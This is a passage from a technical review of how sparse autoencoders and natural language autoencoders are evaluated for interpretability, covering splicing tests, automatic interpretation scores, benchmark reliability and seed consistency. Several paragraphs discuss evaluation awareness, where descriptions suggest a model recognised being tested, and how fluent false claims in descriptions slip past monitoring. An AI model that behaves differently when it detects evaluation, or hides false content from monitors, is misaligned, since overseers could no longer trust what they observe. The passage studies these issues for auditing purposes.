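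A spliced-in loss close to the original shows that the latents carry most of the information the network needs on ordinary text. It doesn't show that anyone understands the latents, because the SAE's encoder supplies their values. Gao and colleagues proposed a harder test. They wrote an explanation of each latent, used only the explanation to predict the latent's value on each token, decoded the predicted values into an activation, and spliced that in.

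An SAE can fail this test because its latents leave out something the network needs or because the explanations are wrong. An explanation that is too narrow removes a latent's contribution where the network needs it, while one that is too broad adds the contribution where it doesn't belong. The loss also weights these mistakes by how much they affect the output. The test still averages over ordinary text and doesn't check the network's steps, but it covers the explanation that an auditor would read.

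Gao and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Small, using simple patterns of tokens as explanations. The spliced network did better than a model that used only pairs of adjacent tokens, and wider and sparser SAEs did better still. But such patterns can't express most of what an auditor would want to know.

Paulo and Belrose ran the test with explanations in English. They replaced one component of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the transcoder's 32,768 latents. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used each explanation to predict how active the latent should be on the last token of a passage. Covering every latent on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions, which helps explain why the test is rare.

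The result was no better than replacing the component's output with zeros, mainly because the predictor activated too many latents that should have been inactive. Only 32 latents are active on any token, so a predictor that correctly rejected 99% of the inactive ones would still wrongly activate about 327, ten times the number that should be active. The actual predictor rejected about 80%, which means over 6,000 false activations. Paulo and Belrose reduced these by adjusting the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be, but the adjustment also removed many correct activations. An explanation can therefore score well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still be nearly useless for running the network.

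This doesn't show that the latents have no accurate explanations, because the sentences were short and the model that applied them was small. When Paulo and Belrose used the true distribution of activations for the adjustment, the spliced network did beat the version with zeros. They got similar results when they ran the test on an SAE.

Natural language autoencoders are a more recent relative of this test. One part writes an English description of an activation, and another converts the description back into an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The usual score is variance explained. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one version reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description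 reached 0.64. So copying could account for much of the score, although other evaluations suggested that it wasn't a major problem in practice.

False claims are harder to detect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one claim in an accurate description with a fluent falsehood. The edit increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Splicing would probably not expose the falsehood either, since nearly identical activations usually produce nearly the same output.

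## What does an automatic interpretation score measure?

Even an SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly would give an auditor only a list of numbered latents, with no description of what each one responds to. When there are millions of latents, researchers use a language model to write the descriptions, and an automatic interpretation score rates them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the usual pipeline:

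1. Run a large sample of text through the network and the SAE (10 million tokens, in their case) and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model, the describer, some passages on which one latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask it what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, along with other passages, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
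4. Compare the predictions with the record.

One latent was active on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The describer wrote that the latent responds to prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

### Four scores

Researchers have several ways to carry out the last two steps.

| Score | What the scorer does | How the answers become a number |
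|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent is on each token | Correlation between predicted and true values |
| Detection | Judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | Success at telling active from inactive passages |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones on which the latent is active | Success at telling right markings from wrong ones |
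| Purity | Labels passages by how well they fit the description | Average precision, which is high if the passages with the strongest activity are the ones that fit |

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing, which cost at most a fifth as much.

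Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to the word "bank", but only in passages about rivers, and the description is just "the word 'bank'". The scorer will do well at fuzzing, since it can tell whether the marks are on the right word. It will do worse at detection if some of the inactive passages use "bank" in the financial sense.

Purity, a more recent score, tests whether strong activity is exclusive to the concept in the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2025 paper by Bruno Puri and colleagues. Suppose we rank five passages by activity, highest first, and the first, second and fourth fit the description. For each passage that fits, we take the share of passages up to and including it that fit, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision is the mean of these, 0.92. If the two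 passages that don't fit had come first, it would have been 0.48.

### Balanced tests and rare latents

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Real text is nothing like this, because most latents are active very rarely. Suppose a description gives the right answer for 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones, so it scores 0.90 on a balanced test. If the latent is active on one text in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 texts looks like this:

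| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the text | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Description doesn't fit | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Someone who used the description to find active texts would flag 10,080 texts, of which only 90 (0.9%) would be active. Many latents are active less often than in this example. Paulo and colleagues put the share of active texts below 0.01% for each latent, and at that rate fewer than one in 1,000 flagged texts would be active.

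If the latent is active on one text in 1,000, the description would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of inactive texts for half of its flags to be correct. A sample of 100 inactive texts is far too small to check this, because a description that wrongly flagged 3% of inactive texts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.

Simulation has a similar weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten passages, five with its strongest activity and five chosen at random. It gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

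The score also depends on which active passages are used. Paulo and colleagues found that a describer shown only the strongest examples writes a concise description that rules out inactive passages well but misses much of the weaker activity. A test that also uses only the strongest examples can't detect this omission. Descriptions based on the full range of activity cover more of it, but some are too broad to be informative.

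### What else goes into the score

We can't tell from a low score alone what went wrong. The latent may not respond to anything in particular. If it does follow a clear pattern, the describer may have missed it or described it badly, or the scorer may have misapplied a good description.

Descriptions are often hard to apply. Huang and colleagues quote the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this covers question marks. More than 30% of the neuron descriptions in Bills and colleagues' collection contain the phrase "related to". The passages can also be too short. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline uses 32-token passages, so a latent that depends on something 200 tokens back would probably score badly even if its meaning is clear.

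Scores also depend on which models write the descriptions and do the scoring. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, larger describers led to higher scores and smaller scorers led to lower ones. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did the simulation for the same descriptions, Claude's scores were higher on average. The latents were the same, so they can't explain this difference. Van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did.

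Leaving out the description can simplify the measurement. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave a judge five passages, four on which a latent is active and one on which it isn't, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They argue that a latent can have a recognisable meaning that nobody can put into a short sentence, and a method that starts with a written description would give that latent a lower score.

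Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for a small language model. People picked the right passage 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four active passages came from the strongest tenth of the latent's activity. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Across latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. A small model that measures how similar passages are had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results after special training, but only 0.42 before it. The score therefore still depends on the scorer, even when no description is used.

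Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which the latent was active on all five passages, but at a different strength on one of them. If a latent stood for a single thing that is either present or absent, the judge could only guess which passage was the odd one, and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when the odd passage came from the weakest tenth and the others from the strongest. So what a latent responds to often changes with how strongly it is active, and a one-sentence description will miss this.

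Paulo and colleagues earlier asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages on which the latents were active. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These comparisons help check whether a language model can stand in for a person. But Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard for interpretability, which is a different construct from faithfulness. Even perfect agreement between people and language models about which passages belong together would not show whether the network uses the latent.

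### What a latent responds to and what it does

All four scores and the odd-one-out test concern the input side of a latent. A latent also has an output side, which is its effect on the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues tested Bills and colleagues' neuron descriptions on both sides.

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons, out of 300,000, whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64% of these sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neurons were active, and the descriptions fitted only 50% of those passages. One neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

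These descriptions contained real information, since pairing them with random neurons produced no matches. But the correlation between simulation score and accuracy on the new test was only about −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 neurons had high simulation scores, which left little variation in the scores. Even so, a very high score did not guarantee an accurate description.

Huang and colleagues tested the output side with interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons carries the year, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried this with several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs.

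On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. They had more effect only on tasks involving numbers, and even there, neurons chosen by their activity did far better. Choosing by activity had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves, but its success shows that influential neurons existed and that the descriptions didn't identify them.

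The error rates may not apply to SAEs. Neurons are often polysemantic, so a short description is likely to fail, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents score significantly higher than neurons. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour as predicted, but that may be because of the neurons rather than the descriptions. As with neurons, though, a test of when a latent is active can't show what it does.

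A description can instead focus on a latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple pattern, because it is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and its detection score was a mediocre 0.6. Its effect is much easier to describe than its inputs, since a full description of the inputs would have to explain how the model predicts that a word about reputation is coming. According to Paulo and Belrose, a 2025 method by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues also bases descriptions on how amplifying a latent changes the output.

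Paulo and colleagues score such descriptions by having the network write text with and without the intervention. A scorer reads each text and assigns a probability to the description, and the score is

average of ln p(description | text with the intervention) − ln p(description | ordinary text)

If the description has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Very strong interventions make the test too easy, since they can make the network repeat a single word, which is simple to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the network's predictions by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence.

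In the layer of Gemma 2 9B studied, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Discarding every latent with a poor input-based score would lose some whose effects are easy to understand. Output-based descriptions are closer to measuring faithfulness because they describe a latent's causal effects, but they show what happens when someone increases its activation, and the network may never use the latent that way on ordinary text.

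### Text that rebuilds the activation

Natural language autoencoders describe whole activations rather than one latent at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them for three Claude models. A verbalizer writes the description, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. They reward the verbalizer for accurate reconstructions. The trained autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

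Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. They report that the descriptions often contain false claims about the input text, at a rate that stays roughly flat during training. They also warn that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur on neighbouring tokens, and confirming the findings by other methods.

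The researchers offer better evidence than the reconstruction score. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activation to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. The researchers also found that descriptions mentioned the model might be being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and that these mentions tended to become rarer when they made the evaluations more realistic.

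This is the kind of network of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, but it is still open to rival interpretations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way even if the model had no beliefs about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the counts only as a relative measure and don't claim that the counts show how confident the model is.

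The reconstruction score looks like a poor guide to whether the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project, trained two of these autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model might be representing, and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. When Claude checked their claims against the input text, it judged 7.6% of the first one's claims to be true and 0.7% of the second's. The first had started at 21%, so its claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

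Both versions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the end of the text, explained 67% of the variance. The model was small and the training data limited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version for Opus 4.6 made much more accurate claims, with 64% of those about themes correct, but it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either version for Qwen.

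*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also used the reconstructor as a judge in its experiment with planted falsehoods. The reconstructor matched activations to their own descriptions rather than to those of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it ranked the original description above a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than chance. The result also depends on the original descriptions being true, which is doubtful because such descriptions often contain false claims.

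More training on the same objective may not help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reconstruction kept improving throughout training, but the descriptions became more informative at first and then less informative about the period of a book excerpt and how the model had solved a maths problem. A short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward also can't cover claims about the model's own processing, which auditors most want, because nobody can check those claims against the text.

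### What a predictive description is worth

People who use automatic interpretation scores can accept all this and reply that a description which predicts activity on new texts has passed a test it could have failed. A latent that is reliably active on Arabic script responds to something that accompanies Arabic script, whatever effect the latent has on the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues, among the method's strongest critics, agree that the descriptions can help researchers explore hypotheses. Van der Ben and colleagues add that this kind of scoring can cover millions of latents, which causal tests currently can't, and they see the two methods as complementary.

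An automatic interpretation score measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activity only on texts like those in the test. Bills and colleagues warned that a description may capture only something correlated with what a neuron responds to, as with the doctors and men in the imagined translation model. Such a description could fail on different data.

Even with that limit, the base-rate example is less damaging than it first seems, because an auditor usually starts from an active latent and reads its description. Of the 100 texts in the table that activate the latent, 90 fit the description, compared with about 10% of texts in general, so activation is good evidence that a text fits. Inactivity is almost no evidence either way, because 10% of the texts that don't activate the latent also fit. If the description were "deception", more than 99% of deceptive texts would not activate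 the latent.

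## Are the scores stable, and do they agree with one another?

A score is useful for choosing between latents, or between SAEs, only if repeating the measurement gives much the same result. Researchers have checked this for automatic interpretation scores and for most of the scores in SAEBench. Averages over a whole SAE are far more stable than the scores of single latents.

### Scoring the same latent twice

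In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 latents at a time from two SAEs, one for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus that the passages came from (a broad mix of text called the Pile, cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 on which the latent was most active;
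- the describer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the description, which a language model paraphrased three times.

For each change they computed an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within the same latent)

This is the same ratio as reliability. At 1, every latent keeps its score whatever the researcher changes, and at 0 the scores contain no lasting information about the latents. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

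| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description should not change its score, because the meaning stays the same. It made little difference to simulation and detection scores but a large difference to fuzzing scores, which is a weakness of fuzzing. The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret. A latent that responds to something in web pages may have nothing to respond to in computer code, so a change in its score could be correct. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and the cleaned web pages, which are both general text.

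The draw is the clearest case of unwanted variation, since a latent's score should not depend on which ten passages were sampled. Detection had an ICC of 0.178 on Pythia. A score's correlation with any outcome is at most the square root of its reliability, so a latent's detection score from one draw can't correlate above about 0.42 with faithfulness or any other outcome. On Apertus the limit is about 0.27.

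The small test sets explain much of this. Each latent had at most ten active and ten inactive passages, and the scorer answered yes or no for each, so one different answer typically moved the detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation across latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, so that one answer could move an average latent well up the ranking. On Pythia, the ten latents with the highest detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one latent in common with the top ten in another.

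The descriptions changed much less than the scores. One Pythia latent got almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The test therefore needs repeating even when the descriptions agree.

Some of the instability in simulation may be peculiar to this experiment. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although the effects of independent random choices for more than 200 latents should nearly cancel out in the average. On Apertus, the averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the five draws were in the same order from lowest to highest. Something in each draw was probably shared across latents and models, such as a random seed that picked passages at the same ranks. Detection's average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia,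 so a common shift can't explain its low reliability.

If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging m draws raises a reliability of r to mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). For detection on Pythia, five draws would give a reliability of 0.52 and fourteen would give 0.75, the level that van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They recommend at least running several draws and reporting the ICC, but say that passing this check would not make a score valid.

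They also compared three SAE designs (ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) while holding the pipeline fixed. Of the variance they divided among the design and the four pipeline choices, the design accounted for at most a few percent on Pythia and about 15% on Apertus. They conclude that a researcher with one corpus and one draw can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the design. The three designs may also be about equally interpretable, in which case even a good score would differ little between them. With one SAE per design and no independent measure of interpretability, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

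### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare whole SAEs. Its eight scores include loss recovered, an automatic interpretation score and a measure of absorption. The other five use concepts that people have labelled in advance:

- In sparse probing, the researcher picks the k latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without some label, such as "French", and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy.
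- In RAVEL, the researcher copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance to recognise professions from examples in which gender always goes with profession. The researcher ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
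- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. The researcher ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.
- In unlearning, the researcher suppresses latents that are active on biology texts and checks whether the model gets worse at biology questions without getting worse at other subjects.

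RAVEL and unlearning measure effects on the language model's output, while SCR and TPP measure effects on the researcher's own classifiers. A perfect SCR or TPP score therefore would not show whether the model uses the latents.

### Running the benchmark again

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited most of the benchmark. The audit tested automatic interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original version uses 5 datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully.

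The first test was to run each score five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, so any variation between runs was noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
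| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for comparing two SAEs that were each scored once. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, and with only five runs to estimate the noise, a gap must be about 3.9 times the standard deviation of a single run to be significant at the usual 95% level. A gap of 0.05 would easily pass this threshold in RAVEL, but in TPP with 50 latents it would be indistinguishable from noise, even though it is more than half of the average score.

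Chanin then trained four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using two designs at two levels of L0, and scored them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose. SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell for all four SAEs, so by those scores the SAEs got worse as they trained. At the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP rose but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign that the score is flawed. That seems a little hasty, because the training objective can reward absorption, so an SAE might really get worse at keeping concepts separate while its reconstruction improves. Data with known features provide a more direct test of the score.

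### Checking the scores against known features

The artificial data came from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). Its activations are sums of features, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, but with some of the complications of real language. About two-thirds of the 16,384 features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and some features are much more common than others.

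Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for the most common quarter of the features. Two measures assessed how well each SAE recovered the true features. One was how closely the latents' decoder directions matched the features' directions, and the other was how accurately the latents' activity indicated which features were active. The table gives each score's rank correlation with each measure. A correlation of 1 means that the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as the measure, and −1 means that it ranks them in the reverse order.

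| Score | Match in direction | Match in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for a combination of features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

At its standard setting, TPP was unrelated to the match in direction. It tracked quality better in a control that used features too rare to expect the SAEs to learn. SCR did reasonably well with 10 latents, but an ideal SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs scored worse. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation at 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variation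 had only five trained SAEs. The audit recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

Sparse probing did best, but the standard for success was lenient, because Chanin accepted a correlation with either measure. For single features with k = 16, sparse probing was slightly worse than an uninformative score at predicting the match in activity. The classifier can learn its own threshold for each latent, so it isn't penalised when a latent is active too often, whereas an auditor who reads a list of active latents doesn't get this correction. Accuracy was also close to its maximum, above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

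This test couldn't include automatic interpretation, which requires real text, or RAVEL, which requires a language model to edit. RAVEL's very low noise is therefore not evidence that it tracks a real model's features.

### Squared error is precise

Plain squared error distinguished between SAEs more clearly than any of the audited scores. Chanin divided the spread in scores across the four SAEs by how much each SAE's score fluctuated from one point in training to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automatic interpretation.

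In a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The versions differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step. Only seven of 34 scores differed enough between versions to confidently rule out noise. Ranking the versions by squared error gave the same order for all three seeds.

Squared error is precise because training minimises it directly and it is averaged over a huge number of tokens, with no classifier or language model to add noise. Neither reason bears on whether the latents are features. Dictionary width would also separate a 16,000-latent SAE from a 65,000-latent one without error, but nobody would take it as a measure of faithfulness. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with too low an L0, squared error was lower for the mixed dictionary than for the correct one, so a precise score would only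 make a researcher more confident in the wrong choice.

The Matryoshka test contains a milder example. The version with one sampled dictionary had lower squared error, while the version with two scored higher on sae-probes with k = 5. Both results held for all three seeds, so more measurements of the same kind wouldn't show which version is better.

### Steady averages and unsteady latents

The two studies' findings on automatic interpretation are compatible. Chanin's score, an average over 1,000 latents, varied by only 0.5% across runs, whereas van der Ben and colleagues found that a single latent's score could change almost completely between draws. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, counting both noise and real differences between latents, the average of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.12/√1,000, or about 0.004, which is the figure in the table.

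So a researcher can use the average score to describe an SAE without knowing which of its latents have good descriptions. This matters because auditors use particular latents. A stable average doesn't help someone who searches an SAE for latents related to deception and keeps the ten with the best scores.

Averaging also removes only errors that differ from latent to latent. A new describer or corpus can shift all the scores together, and scoring more latents wouldn't remove that shift. Chanin changed only the seed, so a difference of 0.016 is reliable for two SAEs that went through the same pipeline, but it isn't a safe threshold for comparing scores from two papers.

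A score can also have low noise without being highly reliable. The average automatic interpretation score hardly changes on a second run, but it differs little between SAEs too. Among the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, differences between versions accounted for only 16% of the score's variance. The rest came from the training seed and from fluctuations during training.

### Do different scores favour the same SAE?

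Scores that measure the same quality should rank SAEs in roughly the same order. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. BatchTopK ranked first and Matryoshka fifth on reconstruction at low L0, but Matryoshka ranked first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, at least for an L0 between about 40 and 200.

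The metrics also conflicted on width. Wider SAEs had better loss recovered and automatic interpretation scores, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider. A researcher who used only the first two metrics would therefore choose the widest SAE available.

Some of this evidence has since weakened. Matryoshka won on five scores, including SCR and TPP, the two that failed Chanin's audit. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts poorly. The results on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still show that the best SAE for reconstruction needn't be the best at isolating concepts.

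Karvonen and colleagues chose the scores to cover different abilities, and they don't regard disagreement as a fault. They argue against combining the scores into one number, since the weights would be arbitrary. This approach is reasonable for choosing an SAE for a particular job, but it is less helpful to someone who wants evidence of faithfulness, because the benchmark doesn't show which of the conflicting scores to believe.

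Chanin measured the agreement directly, leaving out the noisiest scores. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. The original sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs in each group, any one of these correlations could easily be due to chance, but the drop in the average fits the other evidence that SAEBench has trouble ranking similar SAEs.

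The scores could measure the same thing and still correlate at only 0.08, because two scores that measured exactly the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.1, would correlate at only 0.1. The correlation of 0.44 doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, since it could come from L0 alone. The four different SAEs had two levels of L0, and Karvonen and colleagues found that many of the scores depend strongly on L0.

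Scores can also agree because they leave out the same part of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent was active on the same tokens as before but wrote another latent's direction. Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857 and automatic interpretation stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing and automatic interpretation depend only on when latents are active, so their agreement is not evidence that the latents have the right directions.

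### Validating one benchmark with another

Another problem arises when developers judge a new benchmark by an older one. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) was designed to measure interpretability without asking a language model to judge descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about the same subject. An SAE scores well if some latent's average activity differs a lot between the two stories, and if some latent responds to the subject much more or less than usual.

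To check the result, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs, which they call the ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.55. Adding a sparsity penalty and tuning its weight raised the correlation to 0.71. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the weight using the same SAEs on which they report the correlation. The improvement also suggests that some of the agreement comes from a shared dependence on sparsity. Their comparison of designs leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, the design with the most unusual results, because they had no SAEBench scores for it.

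The agreement is useful to anyone who wants a substitute for SAEBench's score that takes less compute, but it adds little evidence that either score is valid. Suppose SAEBench's score has a correlation of 0.7 with true interpretability, and the new score has a correlation of 0.7 with SAEBench's. The new score could still have no correlation with true interpretability, because the two scores might agree only through shared errors. Validating the new score requires evidence from outside both benchmarks, such as known features or the results of interventions.

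### Do two training runs learn the same latents?

All these tests take the SAE as given. A researcher can also use a different random seed to train a second SAE on the same activations, then compare the two dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs.

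The percentage depends on what counts as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their method, pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, so that the paired directions are as similar as possible overall. A latent is shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 45 degrees). Under a looser definition, a latent is shared if the other SAE has at least one decoder direction within that angle of its own.

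Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a practically useful decomposition, not a complete, universal list of the features the model uses. Their results are clear evidence against completeness, but it is less clear whether they show that the latents aren't features. A model may have far more than 131,000 features, and each run may find a different selection of real ones, so two correct but incomplete dictionaries could overlap by only 30%.

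Runs can agree and still be wrong, because an error that the training objective rewards, such as absorption, can recur with every seed. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, but TopK recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The two settings are very different, but the contrast suggests that consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing a design.

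There is still a good case for measuring consistency, because an auditor should at least know if another seed would have led to a different explanation. In a 2025 position paper that Chanin cites, Xiangchen Song and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability should prioritize consistency, and propose a score based on how well the latents of two SAEs match.

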